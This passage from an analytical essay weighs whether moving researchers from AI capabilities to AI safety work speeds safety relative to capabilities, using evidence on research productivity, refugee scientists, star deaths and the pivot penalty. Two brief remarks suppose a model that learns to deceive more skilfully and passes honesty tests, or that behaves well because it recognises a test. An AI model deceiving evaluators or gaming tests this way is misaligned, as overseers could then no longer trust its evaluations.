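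Both sets of findings can be true, because one uses counts of patents and the other, from Bloom and colleagues, uses percentage growth. In Jones and Vollrath's field that finds 100 new ideas every year, output per researcher is constant by the first measure and falls by the second. An essay published by the OECD makes the same point about crops. If a steady effort adds the same number of bushels every year, the growth rate still falls. Relative pace compares growth rates, so Bloom and colleagues' measure is the relevant one here.

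Ideas also have to reach the market before they affect productivity. An essay in *Asterisk* gives the hypothetical example of plant breeders who keep developing better seeds, which farmers do not buy because they have not heard of the seeds or think they are risky. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity even though the breeders were doing as well as ever. New ideas may also lose their value sooner. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and inferred that research results had become obsolete faster.

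Neither measure captures everything that researchers produce. Patents leave out trade secrets and anything that a company publishes freely, and they vary greatly in value. Productivity leaves out ideas that nobody has used yet, and it is affected by much besides ideas, including regulation and the weather. Crop yields don't capture even all of crop research, some of which protects plants against drought or makes pesticides unnecessary. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in an economics newsletter, calculates that this could explain the figures for corn only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83 to 95 per cent since the late 1960s, which its author finds hard to believe.

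### Software and AI algorithms

Software research is closer to AI research than corn research is. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the survey *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the method of Bloom and colleagues to machine learning in a master's thesis described in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. The number of people publishing on computer vision had risen about tenfold, but progress on standard tests had not sped up.

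*Estimating Idea Production* estimates the returns themselves. For the chess program Stockfish, it estimates an r of about 0.8, based on how much the computing power needed to play at a given strength fell between 2013 and 2024. Its estimates for computer vision and several other kinds of software have wide ranges. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes 1.25 from this work as a typical value, but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that value.

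More recently, Ho and Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) provides figures for a rough check. It assumes as its baseline that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given task by a factor of 2.5 a year, and it cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 0.92/0.85, or about 1.1.

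An r of about 1 means that algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if research effort grows about as fast as their efficiency does. At these growth rates, if the number of researchers stopped rising and nothing else changed, the pace would halve in about 14 months with λ at 1, or 28 months with λ at 0.5. For chips, halving would take about 15 years. Capabilities research has kept up its pace by growing very fast, so a slowdown in hiring could slow it more than losing a few hundred people would.

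These estimates are much less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. They depend partly on which researchers are counted. For a chess program, the relevant researchers might be the few people who work on it or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster, which makes returns look lower. Some of the progress also comes from outside the field. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks, a technique that other people had spent decades developing. *Estimating Idea Production* reports that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

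AI companies also bought far more computing power for experiments while they were hiring researchers. If some of the progress came from the added computing power, returns to researchers alone are lower than 1.1 or 1.9. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since nobody can separate the effects without such figures. Head counts are also becoming a worse measure of effort. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described the evidence on software as inconclusive, and the later estimates do not settle the question.

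For safety research there is no estimate of r at all, because nobody has a yearly measure of its results.

### Does a younger field gain more from an extra person?

The immediate effect of moving researchers between two fields depends on the elasticities and the sizes of the fields. The level of research productivity cancels out, because a fall in productivity affects everyone in a field alike. Each chip researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one did in 1971, so with an unchanged λ, 10 per cent more chip researchers would raise the pace by the same percentage today as in 1971.

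The long-run effect depends on r. Suppose safety has an r of 0.3, like the American economy, and capabilities an r of 1.5, near the middle of Ho and Whitfill's range. If 100 people move in the base case, nobody replaces them, and both fields keep the difference in size permanently, safety ends up with just under 3 per cent more results and capabilities with 0.75 per cent fewer. The loss to capabilities is then about a fifth of the combined effect, compared with a twentieth on the day after the move. However, this comparison depends on the scales used to measure each field's results, and nobody knows how a 1 per cent gain in safety results compares with a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of algorithms.

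People who favour moving researchers to safety often argue that a young field still has its easiest discoveries ahead of it. Other fields offer some evidence for this. Fort and colleagues found that breakthrough patents surged during the rise of the personal computer and the internet, then fell steeply, and they conclude that a new technology can bring a temporary burst of ideas. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones showing that inventors have become older by the time of their first patent and work in larger teams. Jones attributes this to the growing amount they have to learn first. A newcomer to safety research has less to read, and on a topic as little studied as controlling untrusted models, many obvious experiments may not have been done yet.

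The amount of work a field has already received matters more here than its age, which is only a rough guide to that amount. Capabilities research on language models is young, like safety research, but many times more people have worked on it. Its researchers have also found new sources of easy improvements, as Stockfish's developers did in 2020. Safety researchers may get new problems that allow easy improvements whenever a more capable model appears. The same models could also make older safety results obsolete, in which case part of each year's work would only replace those results.

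The opposing argument is that discoveries are easy only when researchers have good tools and can recognise success. A plant breeder can weigh the harvest, and an engineer who speeds up a training run can time it. Chan and colleagues argue that companies may automate AI research before most other work, partly because it has many clear measures of success. Success is harder to recognise when a safety researcher trains a model to stop deceiving people, because a model that has learned to deceive more skilfully might pass the same tests as an honest one. Without an agreed measure, a field can spend years on methods that do not work, and its remaining problems may be untouched because nobody knows how to start on them.

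Cancer research fits this second view better. Its productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, so the earliest researchers in the data did not find the most. Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. Cancer research was already an old field in 1975, so it is a poor guide to a field's first decade. But it shows that output per researcher can rise for years as knowledge accumulates. If safety is at such a stage, someone who joins now may find less than someone who joins in ten years, yet still do more good by developing the tests and tools that later researchers will need.

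Even if the optimists are right about easy discoveries, that alone would not change how much moving researchers affects relative pace. Suppose that 1,000 safety researchers produce 1,000 useful results a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, another 100 people would add 49. If the problems were twice as hard and the field produced only 500 results, the same 100 people would add 24. The increase is 4.9 per cent in both cases, although the additional people produce more results when the problems are easier, which is a reason to value them more.

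The youth of safety research could change the percentage gain by changing the elasticity, e_S. If the field has many untouched topics, newcomers can avoid repeating their colleagues' work, and e_S might be 0.8. If it lacks good measures, they might crowd into the few topics where progress is visible, and e_S might be 0.2. Moving 100 people would speed up safety research by 7.9 per cent with the higher elasticity and 1.9 per cent with the lower. Both elasticities are guesses, but even the lower gain is nearly eight times the 0.25 per cent by which capabilities research slows in the base case.

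## What happened when many researchers suddenly joined or left a field?

Wars, political collapses and scientists' early deaths have added researchers to some fields and removed them from others, for reasons unrelated to the fields' prospects. Economists can therefore compare these fields with similar ones over the same years to see how much difference the researchers made. This is better evidence than the long records of chips, crops and medicine, which can't be used to measure the effect of extra researchers because people and money flow to fields that already look promising.

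### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the Soviet period, the authorities opened letters that mathematicians sent abroad and decided who could publish in foreign journals. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s the Soviets wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Hardly anyone had expected this, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind.

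Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), measured how closely the earlier papers of some 29,000 American mathematicians matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared how each person's output changed after 1992. The comparison group was Americans in subjects the Soviets had neglected. An American whose subjects matched perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose subjects were unrelated. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, a third of what the average American published. The typical loss was much smaller, because few people came close to a perfect match. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Americans who supervised doctoral students averaged 0.09.

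The Soviet émigrés brought useful ideas. One of them helped Persi Diaconis of Harvard with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. But the quarter of Americans whose research interests were closest to the Soviets' wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but their number of highly cited papers did not rise.

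Young mathematicians suffered most. Having a perfect match raised a mathematician's chance of giving up publishing in any given year by about half, and the effect was concentrated among those in their first ten years of work. At universities that hired an émigré, younger mathematicians, but not older ones, became about 10 percentage points more likely to leave for another institution, usually a much weaker one.

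Borjas and Doran also estimated in two ways whether the émigrés increased the total amount of mathematics. For 1992 to 1999, they projected each American's output from careers before 1992. For 1992 to 2008, they used data from the whole period and removed the estimated effect of overlapping with the Soviets. The ranges in the last row are calculated from their standard errors.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
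|---|---|---|
| Expected from Americans without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Actually by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| By émigrés in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total | 9,245 | 7,831 |
| Total compared with expected | −2.5% | +3.8% |
| 95 per cent range | −6.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers filled a gap left by missing American ones and did not greatly increase the total. The first calculation supports this well, but the second is weaker evidence because the American shortfall of 149 papers is within the margin of error and is consistent with the émigrés having displaced nobody.

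We can also roughly infer λ, the exponent for duplicated work, from the totals. The émigrés' own papers came to 3.9 per cent of expected output in the first period and 5.7 per cent over the longer one. If λ were 0.5, the total should have risen by about 1.9 and 2.8 per cent respectively. The first figure is slightly above the range in the table, and the second is well inside it. A λ of 0.5 is therefore plausible for mathematics, but so is a much lower value.

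The end of the Cold War might have reduced interest in Soviet-style subjects for other reasons, but the loss remained when Borjas and Doran allowed each of 63 fields its own yearly ups and downs. They could not tell whether the displaced mathematicians had stopped producing publishable work or could no longer find a journal to take it. The difference matters for any comparison with safety research, where people can post their results online without an editor's permission.

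The job market explains much of the displacement. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty in doctorate-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the highest-ranked departments it fell. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. In 1991, 12 per cent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

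Competition for journal space seems to have mattered too. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, overlap with Soviet research did more damage where more émigrés had arrived, and also where mathematicians relied more on journals shared with other countries. Ten countries are too few to measure the two effects precisely.

### German Jewish chemists and American patents

By contrast, an earlier wave of refugees increased patenting by Americans in the refugees' fields. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933, and many of the chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patenting by American inventors in these chemists' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's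 *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

The study covers 1920 to 1970 and uses the patent histories of more than 500,000 inventors. Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) that chemists can patent most of what they invent, while much of the physics of the time was secret. The émigrés might have moved into American fields that were already growing, which would exaggerate their influence, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis with the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field with emigration in mind. They again found a substantial increase.

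The American chemists already in these fields did not become more productive. The growth came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted. Established researchers in mathematics did not gain either, which suggests that the main difference between the two cases is whether the field could take in more people. American mathematics had a nearly fixed number of research posts, whereas inventors need no university post and the patent office does not limit how many patents it grants.

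Part of the difference may come from whom the economists counted. The totals for mathematics include the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, but nobody who entered the subject later. If the Soviets had attracted a generation of new researchers, as the chemists did, those totals would have missed them. However, the evidence on students weighs against this explanation. Students of Soviet advisers published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but only 3 per cent of students had such an adviser. Students of Americans with Soviet-like interests published less than before, and Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that this loss outweighed the gain.

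The main weakness of the chemistry result is that it compares fields with one another. Suppose two fields each produce 100 patents a year, and the researchers who produce 13 of one field's patents move to the other. The fields then produce 87 and 113, a gap of 30 per cent, although the total has not changed. Some of the 31 per cent could likewise come from researchers switching fields. That would disappoint someone who wants more chemistry, but people who encourage moves to AI safety often care about the relative pace of two fields, and for them switching is part of the intended effect.

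### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

The same dismissals also reduced the output of the departments that the scientists left. Some German university departments lost many scientists and others none, and Allied bombs later destroyed some departments' buildings but not others'. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the more affected departments with the less affected ones for both events. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely output varies), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

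Research then relied less on expensive equipment than it does now, so the comparison between people and buildings may not apply to a laboratory that spends heavily on computing power. The dismissals also happened under a dictatorship that was about to start a war, when hiring good replacements was unusually hard.

Borjas and Doran describe two earlier studies by Waldinger that help explain the persistent loss. Doctoral students did worse after their distinguished supervisors left, but the supervisors' colleagues were as productive as before. So the departments probably lost mainly the leavers' own work and the training they gave, and did not find equally good successors. Chemistry and physics as a whole lost less than the departments did, since many of the dismissed scientists carried on elsewhere, including the chemists who went to America.

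A recent case, the war in Ukraine, is harder to interpret because the fall in research output cannot be assigned to any one kind of damage. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22 per cent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction, and collaboration with Russian scientists had dropped by more than 40 per cent.

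### When a star scientist dies

Head counts can mislead because a few researchers do much of the work. Among American mathematicians who published at all between 1978 and 2008, the most common number of papers was one, and the highest was 801. The Soviet émigrés added 1.5 per cent to the number of active mathematicians in the United States, but their past work had received 2.65 per cent as many citations as the work of all American mathematicians, or nearly twice as many per person.

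Losing such a person should therefore do more harm than losing an average colleague. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They listed 12,935 leading researchers, about 5 per cent of the profession, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. For each recent paper by one of these researchers, they used a program that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to collect the papers closest in content. They treated each collection as a subfield, which typically had about 60 papers when the researcher died.

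Azoulay and colleagues compared the 3,076 affected subfields with 31,142 whose stars did not die. They matched them by choosing papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations and a star of similar age. The two groups grew at similar rates until the deaths. The changes afterwards, excluding the star's own papers, were as follows.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
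|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| All | +5%, not clearly different from zero |
| By everyone else, in the top 1 per cent by citations | +38% |
| By everyone else, in the bottom quarter by citations | −3%, not clearly different from zero |

Within five years, outsiders' additional papers had made up for the drop in papers by collaborators. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central topics, but they mainly cited work from outside it and were less likely to build on the star's papers. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

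Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept rivals out by controlling grants and journals. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Entry was strongest where the star had been especially accomplished, and weaker where the star's collaborators formed a close group or could limit access to funding and journals. A star may thus raise the output of collaborators while discouraging work by outsiders, and the two effects roughly cancel out in the number of papers.

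The design is strong because deaths are hard to predict and the results also hold for sudden deaths alone. But the outsiders presumably left other work to enter these subfields, and the study does not measure the loss to the subfields they left. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where they are very large.

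### Do large fields become harder to change?

If established figures can discourage new work, established papers might too, especially in a large field where nobody can read everything. Johan Chu and James Evans studied this in 2021 using about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in larger fields, the list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year, and those papers take a disproportionate share of citations. New papers are less likely to join the list, and those that do tend to rise quickly instead of gathering readers over time. Chu and Evans infer that researchers overwhelmed by new papers fall back on well-known ones, and that this slows progress.

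The most obvious objection is that fields usually grow as they age, so the canon may become more fixed because of age rather than size. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, acknowledge that they cannot directly rule this out. They did compare the two influences, using the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's, which would be 1 if the order never changed. Publishing ten times as many papers a year is associated with a correlation 0.09 higher, about the same increase as for 15 more years of age. The pattern is similar in biochemistry and molecular biology, where size and age are only loosely related.

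They also followed individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in their data. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the top 1 per cent of papers, so the habit is not confined to people who trained when the field was already large. The effect is modest for such a large difference in size.

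Citations are a poor measure of progress. A field's most-cited papers can stay the same because researchers are stuck, or because the papers are right and everyone is building on them. Capabilities research, for example, has advanced very quickly while continuing to build on the transformer. The most-cited papers could also change every year because researchers are following fashions that lead nowhere.

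Even if Chu and Evans are right about the effect of a field's size, moving a few hundred people would hardly matter. If the safety field had 10 per cent more researchers and published 10 per cent more papers, the correlation would be about 0.004 higher. A tenfold increase could make a noticeable difference.

### What carries over to AI research

None of these studies covers AI research, so applying them to it requires inference. The safety field would behave like American mathematics if funders and employers kept the number of posts fixed, and like chemistry if newcomers led to new posts. Both seem possible. The organisations in McAleese's count are small, which suggests they have few senior posts and few people who can supervise beginners. But most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside the known safety organisations, so the field can evidently expand beyond those posts.

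Suppose 40 of the 100 movers in the base case take jobs that other people would have filled, and the people they displace leave safety research. The field then grows by 60 people instead of 100, and its pace rises by 3.0 per cent instead of 4.9. If some of the displaced people take capabilities jobs, capabilities research has a net loss of fewer than 100 people. The evidence from mathematics implies that the displaced would mostly be young, because they compete for their first long-term job with people who already have a track record.

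A senior researcher's effect on the field probably depends on how their work is funded. Someone who takes over an existing team and budget resembles a Soviet mathematician hired by an American department. A researcher who brings new funding and recruits a team is more like the émigré chemists, and could add more than one person's work to the field. Their topic should matter too. Interpretability already has hundreds of papers, so a newcomer there is more likely to compete for jobs and readers than someone working on controlling untrusted models.

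The German departments suggest that an employer doing capabilities research can suffer for a long time after losing good people. But relative pace depends on what the whole field loses, and the study of star deaths suggests that outsiders can make up a loss within a few years. In one respect, a researcher who moves to safety is more like a scientist who dies than one who emigrates, because the old field no longer gets that person's work. However, outsiders may find it harder to continue the work if the researcher's methods are a company secret, whereas the life scientists had published theirs.

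Crowding in large fields is also a weak reason to think that capabilities research has a lower elasticity than safety research. If e_C were 0.25 instead of 0.5, losing 100 people would slow capabilities research by 0.13 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent.

The slowdown could be much larger if the researchers who left were unusually productive. If each of the 100 did as much work as ten average capabilities researchers, the field would lose the equivalent of 1,000 people. With e_C at 0.5, its pace would fall by 2.5 per cent, ten times as much as in the base case, until employers or outsiders made up some of the lost work.

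## What does safety research gain from someone who switches?

The base case assumes that each of the 100 movers produces as much as the average safety researcher, which means a transfer quality, q, of 1. Newcomers might produce much less, because some of what they know is no use in the new work, or they might produce more, if they bring skills that safety research is short of. Nobody has measured q for people who move from capabilities to safety. The closest evidence comes from scientists and inventors who changed topic in other fields, and most of it suggests that the further people move from their old topic, the worse their new work does.

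### The pivot penalty

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measures how far researchers move from one piece of work to the next and how well the new work does. The version that *Nature* published in 2025, *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents.

For each paper, Hill and colleagues counted how often it cites each journal, and did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years. They then calculated the size of the move, which they call a pivot, from the two lists of counts:

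pivot = 1 − (new · old) / (|new| × |old|)

The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the researcher's earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of them. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally often, and now cites B and C equally often, has made a pivot of 0.5. For patents, which often cite no journals, the calculation uses the technology categories of the patents they cite. Large pivots are common in ordinary research, and half of the 2020 papers that were not about covid-19 had a pivot above 0.60.

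A hit is a paper among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The people who make large pivots may be weaker researchers to begin with, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. Papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the same researcher's other work, and papers with the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The second row of the table applies these differences to a researcher whose usual hit rate is 5 per cent.

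| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper is a hit | 7.4% | 2.2% | 0.30 |
| Paper is a hit, same researcher | 7.1% | 3.2% | 0.45 |
| Patent is a hit | 8.0% | 3.8% | 0.48 |
| A later patent cites the paper | – | – | 0.57 |
| Market value of the patent | – | – | 0.71 |

The penalty appears in 93 per cent of 154 scientific fields, and in most of them it has grown over the past five decades. Hill and colleagues think this fits with researchers' increasingly narrow expertise.

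None of these ratios estimates q, which compares a newcomer with the average member of the new field, who also changes topic from time to time. The closest comparison is between a researcher's largest pivots and that researcher's usual work, which gives 3.2/5, or 0.64. Even 0.64 may be too low if all results count, because a small drop in typical quality removes a larger share of the papers that clear a high bar. But if safety depends on a few outstanding results, the high bar is the right one to use.

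Hill and colleagues found large pivots to be even rarer among the top 0.1 per cent of papers than among the top 5 per cent, despite outsiders' reputation for making breakthroughs. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports the objection that people who had changed fields did some of science's foundational work. That is true, but a list of successes leaves out everyone who changed fields and achieved little. A more serious objection is that Azoulay and colleagues found outsiders writing more top papers in a subfield after its star had died. The two results may be compatible, since most of those outsiders had moved only from neighbouring subfields.

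The covid-19 pandemic is the closest thing in the data to a campaign to move researchers towards an urgent problem. It drew in people from many fields, and the median pivot of papers on the disease was 0.82. The penalty remained severe among researchers who took up the subject, with those whose earlier work was further from it tending to write less influential papers.

The penalty may not last, because after three years in a new field, a researcher's recent record consists entirely of work in that field, and the next paper there would count as a small pivot. If q starts at 0.6 and rises steadily to 1 over three years, the 100 movers in the base case shorten ten years of safety work by about 160 days, compared with 170 if they were fully productive from the start. The learning period matters much more to someone who expects dangerous capabilities in two years, because q averages only 0.73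 over that time.

### Reception and selection

Citations depend on a paper's reception as well as its quality, and newcomers to a field have no reputation there and few colleagues to mention their work. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) blames the penalty on the incentives of science. Hill and colleagues tested the effect of reception by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal at about the same time. The penalty was about 28 per cent smaller in this comparison, so reception may account for roughly a quarter of it. Reception is unlikely to explain the whole penalty, because investors also put a lower value on patents that are far from an inventor's earlier work, and they have little reason to care which research community the inventor belongs to.

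The content of the papers suggests another cause. After a large pivot, researchers combine earlier work in more unusual ways but rely less on combinations well established in the field. They have new ideas but lack the background to make them useful. An engineer new to safety might propose an original test for deception without knowing why similar tests had failed.

A second objection is that people who change topic are not a random sample. Some move because their old work is going badly, which would make moving look worse than it is. Others move only when they have an unusually promising idea, which would make moving look better than it would be for someone persuaded by a career adviser. Comparing researchers with themselves controls for lasting differences in ability, but not for the timing of the move. The comparison also treats every listed author alike, so a statistician who helps with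 one biology paper appears to have made a large pivot while still working in statistics.

Events that researchers did not choose are better evidence. Besides covid-19, Hill and colleagues studied cases where earlier findings turned out to be wrong or unreliable, which pushed people away from a line of research. Here too, those who moved further did worse. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention, and suggested the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences as other possible explanations. The referee also questioned the use of journals to measure distance, but classifying citations by field instead gives similar results.

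Some evidence suggests instead that changing direction helps. *Become a better you* (2021) used the publication records of more than 14,000 scientists, largely physicists, to compare each person's later work with their own earlier work. Those who had changed direction more were more likely to have gained citations per paper, and their gains were larger. The number of papers they wrote was unaffected, and a rush into fashionable topics did not explain the result. The comparison covers more of a career than a single paper does, so it may include benefits that come after the learning period. But someone who changed direction and then stopped publishing has no later work to compare, and people who were doing badly had more reason to change and more room to improve. The result is a reason to take a q above 1 seriously for people who stay in the new field, but it gives little reason to expect it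 of everyone.

### What it costs to draw scientists to a new topic

Funders who want more safety research can't assign people to it, so they have to attract them, and what they offer affects who comes. Myers (2020) studied this in *The Elasticity of Science* at the National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invites applications on a particular topic and sets money aside for them. Officials told Myers that they use these calls partly to support areas where the institutes had no active grants. He measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using the same text-comparison method as Azoulay and colleagues.

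Myers's data contain 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in only about 5 of every 10,000. In the online appendix, he estimated in several ways how this rate depends on similarity and on money. In most of these estimates, a call one standard deviation more similar to a scientist's work brought 12 to 24 more applications per 10,000 pairings, while one standard deviation more money brought 2 to 5 more. Similarity mattered three to nine times as much as money. The response was also concentrated among the scientists closest to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

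Biomedical scientists who change fields need new equipment as well as new knowledge, and a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. A capabilities researcher who takes up interpretability can keep using the same chips and much of the same software, but may have to accept a lower salary or lose access to a company's models.

Myers concluded that the additional cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. In two of the simpler estimates in the appendix, winning a targeted grant raised the average impact factor of the journals in which a scientist later published (a measure of how often other papers cite them) by 16 to 18 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for an ordinary grant. With the fullest set of controls, both kinds of grant raised it by about 7 per cent, as one would expect if the advantage came from who applied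 and not from the topics. However, even in the simpler estimates, the difference between the two kinds of grant is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Selection can therefore cancel out the effect of distance on q. Suppose someone with the right background would produce twice as much as the average safety researcher, but loses 40 per cent of that output by being new to the field. Their q is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, so a funder who attracts such people gains more from each of them than from an average researcher already in the field. Someone of average ability who loses the same share has a q of 0.6.

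### How far is safety from capabilities?

Hill and colleagues' measure would barely register many moves from capabilities to safety, because researchers in both fields publish at the same machine-learning conferences and cite papers from them. Someone who stopped designing training runs and started studying the inside of networks might cite almost the same venues as before. The move may really be a short one, or the measure may be too coarse to detect how far the person moved.

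Much of a capabilities researcher's skill carries over to safety work on training methods, evaluations and interpretability. A person who has trained large models knows how to run an experiment on one, why a run fails and which results are probably bugs. But they lack knowledge of how a safety method can appear to work when it doesn't. An engineer who has spent years raising test scores may be slow to suspect that a model is behaving well because it has recognised the test.

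Some safety jobs need a capabilities background more than experience in safety research. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They distinguished between researching new safety methods and building those methods into a company's products. Engineers doing the second have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of experience in industrial software, and nobody outside the leading companies can study it. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. For these jobs, q could well be above 1, since the average safety researcher would be a poor substitute.

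Governance is much further from the work capabilities researchers already do. According to the same interviews, many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. People learn most of this by working in or near government, where much of the job consists of explaining technical matters in meetings and memos, and then compromising. A researcher who understands how models work can still be very valuable to an office where nobody else does, but one who is good at running experiments and impatient with slow decisions might contribute little for years. Theory is also distant, because proving what an agent with certain goals would do requires mathematics that many engineers have never needed, and skill with large training runs doesn't help.

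Most researchers who switch probably move to a topic close to their own. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that physicists' changes of topic depend on how much they would have to learn, and that the community shifts its effort in ways that keep this learning low. Physicists with more diverse collaborators changed topic more, while those with larger networks changed less. If AI researchers behave the same way, most who switch to safety will go into interpretability and evaluations, and few into governance. More distant topics could still gain through a chain of short moves. For example, a capabilities researcher might take over an evaluation project from someone who already advises governments about evaluations, so that person can advise full-time.

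The next table recalculates the base case for 100 people at two values of q. A q of 0.6 might suit a far move or the first year of a nearer one, and a q of 1.2 might suit experienced people who move a short distance. As before, nobody replaces the 100 people in capabilities research.

| Transfer quality | Safety pace | Capabilities pace | Relative pace | Time saved on ten years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
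| 0.6 | +3.0% | −0.25% | +3.2% | 105 days |
| 1 | +4.9% | −0.25% | +5.1% | 170 days |
| 1.2 | +5.8% | −0.25% | +6.1% | 200 days |

Doubling q nearly doubles the effect on relative pace. Even at a q of 0.6, safety research speeds up by about twelve times as much as capabilities research slows down. A pivot penalty of the size that Hill and colleagues found would therefore not reverse the case for moving, but it would make the choice of person and job more important. Fifty people with a q of 1.2 add as much to safety research as 100 with a q of 0.6, and need half as many desks and salaries.

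### Supervisors and managers

A newcomer's output also depends on whether anyone has time to help. MATS Research's interviewees described many talented junior researchers trying to enter a field with too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few others before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money to hire more, and an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its existing staff. Employers have responded by hiring mainly people who need very little supervision. But some larger organisations clearly had room for more people and could not hire them because of internal limits on head count.

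These are the impressions of employers and funders, summarised by an organisation that runs a training programme and asks for donations to support it. They do not show how many more people the field could absorb, but the shortage they describe is specific enough to affect the calculation. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 safety researchers are senior, and that each already supervises four others, the most they can. If all 100 movers need supervision, nobody will be free to supervise them, and they will either work badly or take places from other people. If 20 of the movers can soon supervise four people each, they can supervise the other 80. A senior capabilities researcher who has led a team may therefore be worth more to safety than their own research would suggest, if they learn enough about the subject to tell a good project from a bad one.

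People who are not researchers can provide some of the missing supervision. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research management as a substantial bottleneck, because the job requires both management experience and some familiarity with safety research, and most people who care about the problem would rather do research. Good research managers need not be great researchers, and former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. The field is also short of executives. A capabilities team leader whose technical knowledge is out of date could therefore have a low q as a researcher but a high q as a manager.

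Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project before they can contribute, and only the people already doing the work can teach them. Larger teams also spend more time on coordination, since doubling a team from eight people to 16 raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 28 to 120. Finally, some tasks cannot be divided.

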